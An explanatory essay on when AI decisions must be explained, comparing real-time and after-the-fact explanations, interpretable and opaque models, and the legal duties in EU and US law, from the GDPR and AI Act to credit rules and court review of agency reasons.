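# Whether AI decisions must be explainable as they are made or only afterwards, and what this costs in performance

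## What it means to explain a decision during or after it

Banks, hospitals, carmakers and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make decisions or to advise the people who make them. Most of these systems rely on a machine-learning model, a program that learns its rules from patterns in past data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Such a model can give an accurate answer without anyone knowing how it got there, and the field of explainable AI looks for ways to find out. Some decisions require someone to understand them before they take effect, while for others it is enough that someone can account for them later to the person affected, an investigator or a court.

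### Three decisions

Suppose a bank refuses a loan based on a scoring model. The loan officer may want to know why before the bank sends the refusal, while she can still spot a wrong income figure or ask for a payslip. The applicant learns of the refusal some days later, and an explanation lets him correct an error, challenge the decision, or pay down a debt before he applies again. The following year, a regulator may ask whether the model treats some group of applicants unfairly, which can't be determined from the explanation of a single refusal.

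In a hospital, software monitors a patient's pulse, temperature and blood results and sounds an alarm for sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The nurse and doctor want an explanation within minutes, so they can check whether a reading came from a loose sensor, order tests, start treatment or dismiss the alarm. If they dismiss it and the patient dies, the hospital's investigators will want to know what the software showed at the time. It will be too late to help the patient, but they can change the alarm or the ward's routine.

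The third case is a car that brakes automatically because its software takes a shape on the road for a pedestrian. The driver has only a fraction of a second, which is too short to read or hear an explanation. She could have read in the handbook beforehand what the brakes react to. Afterwards, the driver who hit her from behind, the insurers, the manufacturer's engineers and perhaps a court will ask what the sensors registered and why the software treated it as an obstacle. They can use the answers to settle who pays or to repair the fault.

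### The parts of an explanation

In *In Terms of Explainability*, Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026) compared four of the many definitions of "explanation" used in engineering and merged them. They define an explanation as information that helps someone understand a matter, in a given context and for a given goal. The word is therefore vague until one names the explainer, the recipient, the matter explained and the purpose. For the sepsis alarm, the recipient might be the nurse, the matter why the alarm went off for this patient tonight, and the purpose to decide whether to wake the doctor. The explainer could be the alarm software itself or a second program that analyses it, since Leue and colleagues allow one system to explain another.

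*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), starts from the idea that an explanation has to change with its recipient. In a NIST news item, Phillips illustrated this with two Star Trek characters. A doctor may need only Spock's account of why the machine recommends a treatment, while the patient may prefer Kirk's account of how it relates to his life.

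An explanation's purpose also determines how long it should be. In an example from Phillips and colleagues, a tornado alert tells people to take action and gives almost no reasons, which is right because they must understand it fast. An engineer debugging a system can work through pages of explanation. According to Inside Global Tech's *AI Standards Update* (2020), NIST's first draft classified explanations by how long the recipient has to respond and by their level of detail. The final report sorts them by purpose and style instead, but the draft's time dimension was more useful for choosing whether to explain a decision during or after it.

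The two groups disagree about whether an explanation must be correct. Leue and colleagues ultimately count only provably correct information that measurably helps the recipient as an explanation. Phillips and colleagues treat correctness as a separate property, which an explanation may have or lack. Their usage is more practical because, with many AI systems, the correctness of the explanation is in doubt. This property is usually called faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the output. It does not depend on whether the decision was right. For example, if a patient's pulse is fast from climbing stairs and sets off a false sepsis alarm, an explanation that cites the pulse is still faithful.

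### Before, during and after

Leue and colleagues define the timing of an explanation by comparing when it is given, $t_E$, with when the event it explains happens, $t_X$. The explanation can come before the event ($t_E < t_X$), during it ($t_E = t_X$) or after it ($t_E > t_X$). In their case study, a passenger in an autonomous car hears about roadworks and a faster route before the car changes course. In another example, a man gives up on a smart coffee machine that won't take his order and only later learns from a message on his phone that it was cleaning itself.

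Whether an explanation comes during or after a decision depends on which event counts as the decision. Suppose a bank's model computes a loan refusal on Monday, a loan officer reviews it on Tuesday and the letter goes out on Wednesday. An explanation on Tuesday comes after the computation but before the refusal takes effect. Only the latter matters to the loan officer, who can still stop the letter. A *real-time explanation* therefore reaches a person before the decision takes effect or while that person can still change it. An *after-the-fact explanation* comes once the decision has taken effect. If the applicant later wins an appeal, his explanation is still after-the-fact, because the bank has made a second decision.

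In the loan case the window between output and effect lasts two days, and a bank could make it longer. At the bedside it lasts minutes. In the car there is almost no window, and the only explanation that could come before the event is a general one about how the brakes work. Software agents have several windows because they carry out a chain of actions, such as planning and booking a trip. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, write that an agent could give an explanation during planning, after planning but before it acts, after some or all of its actions, or at the very end. They note that explanations usually come last, and propose giving them before any step that the user cannot reverse.

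### Interpretable and opaque models

How easily anyone can explain a decision depends heavily on the form of the model. An *interpretable model* is simple enough that a person can follow how it gets from inputs to output. Credit scoring is the classic example. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its models with logistic regression, which multiplies each factor by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. FICO gave interpretability as a reason for this choice. The table below uses the kinds of factor Lipton lists, but the bands, points and applicant are invented.

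| Factor | Points available | This applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Average age of accounts | under 2 years: 10; 2 to 5 years: 25; over 5 years: 40 | 3 years: 25 |
| Debt as a share of credit limits | over 60%: 5; 30% to 60%: 20; under 30%: 35 | 65%: 5 |
| Late payments in the last two years | two or more: 0; one: 20; none: 45 | one: 20 |
| Accounts in good standing | fewer than three: 10; three or more: 20 | four: 20 |
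| **Total (the bank lends at 90)** | | **70** |

Anyone can check the refusal by adding up the points, and can also see what would have reversed it. The applicant would have passed with 100 points if his debt had been below 30% of his credit limits, or with 95 if he had not had the late payment. Bringing his debt down to 50% of his limits would not have been enough, because he would have had only 85 points.

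A neural network, a model built from layers of calculating units, can take the same four facts as inputs. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds them up, applies a fixed formula to the sum and passes the result on. A network with two layers of 64 units and a single output is tiny by current standards, yet it has 4,545 adjustable numbers, and the applicant's debt influences the result along 4,096 paths. Nothing in the network is hidden, and a person with a calculator could reproduce its output. But none of the numbers along the way stands for anything a banker would recognise, such as a late payment or a heavy debt. Such a model is *opaque*, meaning that a person cannot follow its path from inputs to output by inspecting it.

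Lipton separates two tests that this comparison combines. The first is whether a person can step through every calculation in a reasonable time, and the second is whether each part of the model has an intuitive meaning. The points table passes both and the network fails both, but many models fall in between. A points table with two thousand factors would fail the first test, and Lipton argues that a very large linear model or a very deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Judging a model's transparency therefore requires looking at its size and at what its inputs mean, not just its type.

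A model can be opaque because it is secret, even if it is simple. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" both for a function too complicated for anyone to comprehend and for one that a company keeps proprietary. If the bank keeps its points table secret, the applicant understands the decision no better than he would if a neural network had made it. The bank can fix that by showing him the table, but showing him the network would not help him much.

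### Two meanings of "post hoc"

Engineers can use a separate method to compute an explanation for an opaque model's decision, called an *added explanation*. One common technique, which Lipton describes, fits a small linear model to the opaque model's behaviour on cases close to the one being explained, and uses the small model as the explanation. Rudin objects that a second model can reproduce the first one's outputs while using different information. Her example is a model that uses age and criminal record to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both correlate with race in the data, so an added explanation that the model predicts an arrest because the person is black could match the predictions fairly well, even though the model never used race.

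The research literature calls added explanations "post hoc", Latin for "after this", but works differ on what the explanation comes after, which causes much confusion. In *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (2026) and *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), the term means that engineers apply the method after training the model. Leue and colleagues use it only to mean that the explanation follows the event. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes post-hoc methods as separate models and adds that the explanation comes after the model's decision. *Explainable AI for clinical risk prediction* (2023), a survey of medical models, also combines "after the fact" with "separate from the model". *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) acknowledges that the terminology is not standardised.

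The terms "real-time" and "after-the-fact" describe when an explanation arrives, while "interpretable model" and "added explanation" describe where it comes from. The sepsis software might run an added method each time it sounds an alarm and immediately show the nurse the three most influential readings. The literature would call that explanation post hoc, even though it arrives in time to act on. A bank, on the other hand, might retrieve its old points table from the archive five years after a refusal and show a court how the applicant scored 70. That explanation comes long after the decision but involves no added method.

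### One decision or the whole model

An explanation can be local, covering a single decision, or global, covering the model's behaviour across all cases. The points table provides both, since the table is the whole model and one applicant's row of points explains that applicant's decision. Many added methods provide only local explanations. One of them, the saliency map, marks the parts of an image that most influenced an output. Lipton warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

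Some faults are visible only in a global view of the model. Lipton describes a model for predicting death from pneumonia that assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that kept them alive. A doctor who saw only one patient's explanation might take "asthma: lowers risk" for a quirk of the case, while someone reading the whole model would see that it was a rule. Brożek, Furman and colleagues (2023) observe in *The black box problem revisited* that some legal requirements likewise apply to a system as a whole and others to particular decisions.

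### Causes and reasons

An applicant who asks a bank "Why did you refuse me?" may want to know what in the data and the model caused the refusal, or he may want the grounds on which the bank defends it as correct. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) makes this distinction for legal decisions. It defines explaining as naming the main factors that led to a result, and justifying as showing that the result is right and just. A justification usually appeals to a rule broader than the case, for instance that the bank does not lend to people who already use most of their credit. *Modelling GDPR-Compliant Explanations for Trustworthy AI* (2021) adds a narrower kind of justification, based on what the rules permit, require or forbid.

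It is possible to explain how a decision was made without justifying it, and vice versa. If a company refuses a customer because of a late payment by someone else with the same name, the late payment explains the refusal but doesn't justify it. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) quotes a definition under which a justification shows why a decision is good and "may or may not do so by explaining how it was made".

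Brożek and colleagues argue that all that should matter is whether someone can defend a decision once it has been made. Research in psychology, they argue, suggests that human judges reach most decisions unconsciously and find the arguments afterwards, and nobody rejects a judgment for that reason. They sketch a system with two parts, one that proposes a decision from patterns in past cases and another that searches for a legal justification and rejects the proposal if it finds none.

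The argument holds only if the way a decision was reached has no bearing on whether it is acceptable, and Brożek and colleagues acknowledge that they need this premise. Discrimination is the obvious problem for the premise. Lipton points to hiring and college admissions, where journalists and social scientists have found that stated reasons such as "leadership" or "originality" often disguised choices based on race or gender. So a person who suspects that a bank turned her down for her ethnicity needs to know what the model responded to, because a well-argued letter justifying the decision cannot settle whether her ethnicity affected it.

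### The question in three parts

The kind of explanation a system needs depends on three questions, including when somebody has to understand the decision. The law partly determines that timing. The rest depends on human oversight, meaning a person's ability to understand, question, override or stop a system's output, and on whether there is time for any of these. The time available ranges from minutes for the nurse to almost none for the driver.

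The next question is whether *reconstruction* can replace understanding a decision as it is made. Reconstruction means establishing from stored records what a system received, computed and put out in a particular case, and on what grounds. It requires a *decision record*, saved when the decision is made, of the inputs, the model version, the output, the rule applied and anything a person did. It may also involve *replay*, in which engineers run the same model on the same inputs to reproduce its output. *A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI* (2017) treated recording and faithful replay as one ingredient of explainable decisions, because engineers can then alter the inputs and see what changes. An investigator could remove the shadow from the car's camera image and find out whether the car would still have braked. Without such experiments, replay only confirms what the model did. Even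 a perfect reconstruction comes too late for anyone who needed to intervene.

Ways of explaining a decision also differ in how they affect performance, which here covers accuracy, speed, running cost and the range of tasks a system can handle. Researchers dispute how often interpretable models are less accurate than opaque ones. An added explanation does not change the model's predictions, but it takes computing time and the recipient's attention. A decision record needs storage and people who can still read it years later.

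## Finding out when the law requires an explanation

A bank that lends in both Vienna and Chicago must give its applicants several explanations, each with its own deadline. Some are due before the bank scores anyone, some when it sends a refusal, and some only if the applicant asks. Other duties cover what the bank's own staff must be able to understand, and these produce nothing that the applicant sees.

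Two laws matter most in the European Union (EU). The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and gives people rights over data about them, including rights against decisions machines make from it. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems themselves and reserves its main duties for "high-risk" ones. These are systems for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in products that safety law already covers. Under the Act, a system's provider is the company that develops it, and its deployer is the organisation that uses it. A third EU law, the Platform Work Directive, protects people who find work through apps.

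The United States has no general law requiring explanations of AI decisions. Regulation B governs credit refusals, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical software, and Colorado and California have written their own rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on machine learning for aircraft and air traffic control.

| When it falls due | Source | Who receives it | What they receive | Status |
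|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | GDPR Articles 13 and 14 | Person the data describe | General logic and likely consequences | In force |
| Before use | AI Act Article 13 | Deployer | Instructions for interpreting the output | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Before use | California rules | Consumer | Notice of the system and how it works | From January 2027 |
| While the decision can change | AI Act Article 14 | Person supervising the system | Means to interpret, override or stop it | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
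| While the decision can change | FDA guidance | Clinician | Basis of a recommendation | Issued January 2026, not binding |
| While the decision can change | EASA, "operational" explainability | Pilot or controller | Explanation suited to the time available | Guidance |
| On notice | Regulation B | Credit applicant | Principal reasons, normally within 30 days | In force |
| On notice | Colorado rules | Consumer | Principal reasons, in the 2024 version | Due in 2027 |
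| On notice | Platform Work Directive | Platform worker | Written reasons by the day of effect | National laws due December 2026 |
| On request | GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | Person the data describe | How the system used their data, normally within a month | In force |
| On request | AI Act Article 86 | Person affected | The system's role and the decision's main elements | August 2026 on paper |
| On request | California rules | Consumer | Logic and outcome in their case, normally within 45 days | From January 2027 |
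| After the event | EASA, "development and post-ops" explainability | Engineers and investigators | Detailed technical account | Guidance |

### Before the system is used

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require an organisation that makes automated decisions about people to tell them so, give them "meaningful information about the logic involved", and describe the significance and likely consequences. If the organisation collects the data from the person, it must do this when it collects the data. If it gets the data elsewhere, such as from a credit bureau, it must do this within a reasonable period, at most one month. The information can only be general, because there is no decision yet. A bank can tell an applicant that it scores his debts and late payments, but it can't yet tell him why he got 70 points.

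These duties apply to decisions covered by Article 22, which are those "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, about a German credit bureau, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for lenders to avoid the duties by having an employee sign off each score from an outside agency. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the score itself counts as an automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to deal with a customer. The agency that calculates the score can therefore owe an explanation even though the lender sends the refusal.

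Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it properly. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its limits and the arrangements for human oversight. The instructions must describe any ability the system has to produce information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", so the Act leaves room for systems that offer no separate explanation of each result. A hospital buying the sepsis alarm would get information that helps staff decide when to trust it but does little to explain why it went off in a particular case.

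Providers were to comply with this article from 2 August 2026. Days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the deadline. According to its preamble, the technical standards and the national bodies that are to check compliance were not ready in time. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The earlier date applies to the credit model because the Act treats scoring people's creditworthiness as high-risk, as the industry federation Leaseurope notes in *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

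The delay doesn't cover the whole Act. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, says the postponed requirements are in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and warns against assuming that every deadline has moved. Those sections include Article 13, the oversight rules of Article 14, and Article 26(11), which requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them.

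California's privacy regulator has adopted rules for technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, jobs and health care. Businesses must comply by 1 January 2027. They will have to notify consumers before using the technology on them, explain how it works, and in many cases let them opt out. As in Europe, the advance notice can describe only the system, because there is no result yet.

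### While the decision can still be changed

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with serious effects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In all other cases, a human must take part before the decision takes effect, and a later explanation cannot replace that involvement.

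*Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary published by the European Data Protection Board in October 2026, describes how the Dutch data protection authority investigated complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software automatically suspended drivers' accounts if it flagged possible fraud or if their customer ratings fell too low. Persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation. The authority found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and, separately, had told drivers too little about them. It imposed a single fine of €824,990,000 for both violations.

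In the authority's statement, quoted in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), deputy chair Monique Verdier said that such decisions should "have been looked at first by a human being". The word "first" places that review before the block. Even if Uber had sent every driver a full and accurate explanation when it blocked the account, it would have answered only the complaint about information. The drivers would still have lost their income without anyone having looked at their cases.

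Uber disputes the findings, arguing that a person was always involved in permanent deactivations and that most suspensions were short, as IO+ reports in *Uber fined €825M* (2026). It also calls the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. CNIL, the French regulator, which worked on the case with its Dutch counterpart, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber says it gave up the practices years ago. It has appealed, and the appeal was still pending in early November, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve in *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). The ruling is one regulator's reading of Article 22, and a court may read it differently.

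In the Dutch authority's view, having a person merely click "approve" would not have helped Uber. It argued in a March 2025 draft that reviewers need genuine authority to overrule the software and must use it when a case calls for that, PPC Land reports. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) adds that the final guidance of July 2025 expects reviewers to weigh all relevant factors, including ones the algorithm never received. A reviewer who sees only a fraud flag could hardly do this. She needs to be told, before the driver is taken offline, which trips looked suspicious. The GDPR does not entitle her to a real-time explanation, but without one her review is unlikely to count as meaningful.

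Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Article 26 requires deployers to choose people for this role who have the necessary competence, training and authority.

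Article 14 nevertheless does not require an explanation with each output. Oversight measures have to fit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, and the article mentions interpretation tools only as something to take into account. A provider could try to comply by providing good training and a clear display of the input data. Whether that is enough for an opaque model depends on whether the supervisor can spot a wrong output, and the Act gives no test for this. The article's strictest rule concerns systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on such a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although the Act allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

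Under US law, software that advises clinicians is not a medical device, and so isn't subject to the FDA's device rules, if it meets four conditions. The fourth is that the clinician can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on them. The FDA recommends meeting this condition by providing plain-language information about the software's inputs, its logic and the data behind it. A company that can't or won't provide such an explanation may still sell its software as a device under those rules.

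In its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support, the FDA treated software for time-critical decisions as failing the third condition, which concerns the type of advice the software gives. The January 2026 guidance moved time-critical use to the fourth condition. It fits better there, because a clinician may have no time to check the basis for an urgent recommendation, however clearly the screen explains it. The 2022 version gave a sepsis alarm as an example of a device. Under the newer reasoning, such an alarm is still a device even with an explanation if the nurse has to act before she can read and assess it. The FDA would then look for evidence that the alarm works, which is the usual basis for clearing a device.

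EASA distinguishes two kinds of explainability by who uses the explanation. "Operational" explainability is for people using a system in flight or on duty, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. "Development and post-ops" explainability is for engineers and certifiers beforehand and investigators afterwards, and is accompanied by separate objectives for recording data. If software proposes turning an aircraft, the controller might see only the other aircraft it would avoid and the seconds left to respond. An engineer examining the proposal the next day could go through the sensor data and the model's internal values.

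EASA expects applicants for approval to define when operational explanations will appear, taking account of how urgent the situation is and what the user needs. This is closer to a real-time duty than Article 14, but it is only guidance, and applicants justify the timing case by case. The AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems apply to aviation only indirectly, through aviation law. The amendments in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* require the authorities to take those requirements into account when they write rules for AI safety components in aircraft.

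### When the decision is announced

American credit law required lenders to give reasons for refusals long before they used neural networks. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender takes adverse action on an existing account, such as closing it, it must send notice within 30 days of that action. The notice must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that he can ask for them within 60 days. If he asks, the lender has 30 days to answer.

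Under the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons given by a lender that uses a scoring model must be factors it actually scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant would find it odd. Giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. To find the principal reasons, the lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who narrowly passed, or with the average for all applicants.

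The two methods can rank the reasons differently. Suppose the man who scored 70 in the points table had 5 points for debt and 20 for late payments. If people who narrowly passed averaged 22 and 27 (all averages here are invented), he fell 17 points short on debt and 7 short on late payments, so debt comes first. If all applicants together averaged 16 and 36, the gaps are 11 and 16, so late payments come first. Both rankings describe the same calculation correctly, and both would be lawful, but he could draw different conclusions from them about what to fix before he applies again.

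A lender using an opaque model has to estimate each factor's effect with a separate explanation method, and a method that fits the model badly may name a factor that made no difference. A notice citing that factor would violate Regulation B, which requires the actual reasons. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that enforces these rules, took the position that a lender cannot excuse a vague or inaccurate notice by pointing to the complexity of its algorithm. That position followed from the regulation itself. A lender may use a neural network if it can accurately state the reasons for its decisions.

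Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, extended the idea beyond lending to jobs, housing, education, health care and other fields. A company that used a high-risk system to decide against someone would have had to disclose the principal reasons, how far the system contributed, and the type and source of the data. It would also have had to offer a chance to correct wrong data and to appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Lawmakers reopened the Act before it took effect, and the state's rules are now due in 2027. Companies should therefore plan from the text that will be in force then and use the 2024 version as a guide to its general direction.

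The Platform Work Directive sets the tightest deadline. If an automated system takes or supports a decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, the platform must give written reasons without undue delay, and no later than the day the decision takes effect. The directive also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or end an account. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. A driver in the position of the French complainants would then get the review that Verdier found missing, and an explanation by the day the decision took effect, without having to ask.

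### When the person asks

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets a person ask for the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to give in advance. The organisation must answer without undue delay and within one month of the request. It can take two more months if the request is complex or it has many requests to handle. For years lawyers disagreed about whether Article 15(1)(h) entitled people to an explanation of the decision in their own case or only to a general description of the system.

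In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled most of that dispute. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, identified in the judgment as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. The agency told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which was inconsistent with the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not told her enough, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and CK went back to court.

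The Viennese court then asked an expert what the agency should hand over. His list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. He also wanted a list of the scores the agency had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

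The Court of Justice instead started from the purpose of Article 15(1)(h), which is to let people use their rights under Article 22(3) to give their view of an automated decision and contest it. They can't do so without understanding the reasons for the decision. The Court therefore recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The explanation must cover the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough.

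Under the ruling, clarity matters more than completeness. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how far different data about her would have changed the result. The bank could tell the refused borrower how much he would have had to cut his debts to pass. That explanation is much shorter than the expert's list and probably more useful to him. But it makes it harder for him to check that the bank is telling the truth, which was CK's problem, since the score she received did not match the decision.

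Under the Court's ruling, a company that objects that an explanation would reveal a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right of access. According to the Data Protection Hub's summary, *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in camera proceedings apply where trade secrets prevent disclosure. Austria may not make a general rule that excludes trade secrets from the right of access.

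The judgment does not forbid opaque models. But the words "actually applied" mean that an organisation relying on an explanation added afterwards should be able to show how faithful it is to the model. The organisation also needs a record of each decision, since a request for an explanation may arrive much later. National courts have begun to apply the same reasoning. PPC Land reports that a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA in November 2025 to explain individual score calculations.

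The Dutch authority is trying to turn the ruling into instructions. In April 2026 it published draft guidelines on the content, timing and presentation of explanations for fully automated decisions, according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026). PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) describes the 31-page draft as a response to the spread of automated decisions in areas from car hire to loans. The draft would require two forms of explanation, general and specific, as Digital Policy Alert notes in *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026). This fits the GDPR's split between information given in advance and an answer given on request.

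The authority has voiced concern about opaque models but has not proposed banning them. CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, which announced a workshop on the draft in May 2026, included the authority's warning that the black-box nature of some systems "poses serious risks to transparency" and mentioned the growing use of language models in workplace software. The consultation closed on 26 May, and the authority planned to publish the guidance later in the year. No final version appears to be out yet, so companies can use the draft to see what one regulator expects but cannot treat it as settled.

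Article 22 of the GDPR may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. PPC Land reports that the new text would also make clear that a company may automate a decision even if a human could have made it. The proposal is in a separate bill from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act and the laws on aviation and machinery but not the GDPR. Mills & Reeve still treated the old Article 22 as the law in November 2026. The United Kingdom has already loosened its version, although companies there must still inform people and let them get a human review.

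Article 86 of the AI Act closes a gap in the GDPR. If a loan officer genuinely reviews each score before deciding, the decision may not be "solely" automated, and the refused applicant may have no right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR. Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output, if they have legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person considers that they harm her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can demand clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers the uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure, and applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. Article 86 sets no deadline for the explanation.

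It is uncertain whether people can use this right today. The amended Article 113, which sets the Act's dates, postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and keeps the date of 2 August 2026 for everything it does not mention. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on its face it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is in the postponed part. This could mean that Article 86 covers no systems until December 2027. One can also argue that it already covers the systems listed in Annex III, because it refers directly to that list, which the delay did not change. A deployer that already has to answer requests under the GDPR would lose little by assuming that Article 86 applies now.

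California's rules will add a right of access from January 2027. A consumer can ask for the logic of the technology and the outcome in her case, and the business normally has 45 days to reply, with a possible extension of another 45.

### Who can demand a real-time explanation

None of these laws gives people a general right to have a decision about them explained before it takes effect. They get information about the system in advance and an explanation of their own case afterwards. Even *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which requires that people understand a decision before they contest it, applies only once the decision has been made. The Platform Work Directive comes closest, but a platform could meet its deadline by sending the reasons at the moment it blocks a worker's account, leaving the worker no chance to object first.

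The duties that apply while a decision can still change all concern the person in charge of the system. This person is the supervisor under Article 14 of the AI Act, the clinician for the FDA, and the pilot or controller for EASA. In each case, the explanation is meant to help that person do something, such as catch an error or take back control, and a provider may be able to achieve this in another way. A legal department that asks only whether it must explain a decision will therefore miss the more demanding question in these texts of whether the supervisor could really have decided otherwise with what she knew at the time.

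The law barely requires even this of a car that brakes by itself. Cars fall under separate approval rules, and the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply to them only indirectly, as with aircraft. Since the driver has no time to step in, her protection has to come from testing before the car is sold and from records that someone can examine after a crash.

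## What a court needs in order to review a decision

Someone who gets an explanation and still thinks the decision is wrong can ask a court to look at it. If a public body made the decision, the usual route is judicial review. The judge asks whether the body had the power to decide, followed the right procedure and had proper reasons, but normally not whether she would have decided the same way. For example, if a city uses a scoring model to allocate housing subsidies and turns down a tenant, the judge will ask what the city relied on when it refused him and whether the law allowed it to rely on that. She will not work out who deserves the subsidy most.

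The judge can review the refusal long after it was made, so she does not need a real-time explanation. But by the time the case reaches her, the city has hired lawyers, read the tenant's objections and perhaps thought of better reasons than it had when it made the decision.

### Reasons the agency had when it acted

American courts handle this problem with a rule about timing, which goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility company had bought some of its preferred shares while the Commission, which regulates the securities markets, was considering plans to reorganise the company. The Commission accepted that they had paid a fair price and hidden nothing, but it approved a plan that gave them only their money back plus 4% interest, while other holders of the same shares received stock in the new company.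 It said it was applying principles from earlier court judgments about people in positions of trust. The Supreme Court found no such principle in those judgments.

The Commission then offered the Court a better argument, that managers control the timing of a reorganisation and that its long experience with reorganisations justified a strict rule. The Court refused to uphold the order on that ground because the Commission had not relied on it when it issued the order. Congress had left this judgment to the Commission, so the judges could not make it themselves, although an appeal court may uphold a lower court's correct result even if the lower court gave a wrong reason. The case went back to the Commission, which "recast its rationale, and reached the same result", as the Supreme Court put it when it upheld the new order in 1947.

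An agency may still explain itself more fully later. In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), the official who licenses national banks had refused to allow a new one in Hartsville, South Carolina. He gave his reasons in two short letters, the second of which said he could not conclude that another bank was needed. An appeals court found this explanation inadequate and ordered a trial with new evidence. The Supreme Court reversed that order. It held that a reviewing court should use the existing record and may ask the official for sworn statements that explain his decision. But the court had to judge the refusal by the reason given in his letter, and send the application back to him if the record did not support that reason.

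The Court applied the rule to a far larger decision in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020). In September 2017 Elaine Duke, the acting head of the department, ended a programme that protected from deportation some 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. The only reason she gave was that the programme was unlawful. Nine months later, after courts had found fault with that explanation, her successor issued a memorandum with further reasons, including several policy reasons. The Court refused to consider the new reasons, writing that an agency "may elaborate later on that reason (or reasons) but may not provide new ones". It then found Duke's decision arbitrary because she had not considered how far people had come to rely on the programme, or whether to keep the protection from deportation while ending the work permits and benefits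 that came with it, and the department had to reconsider the matter.

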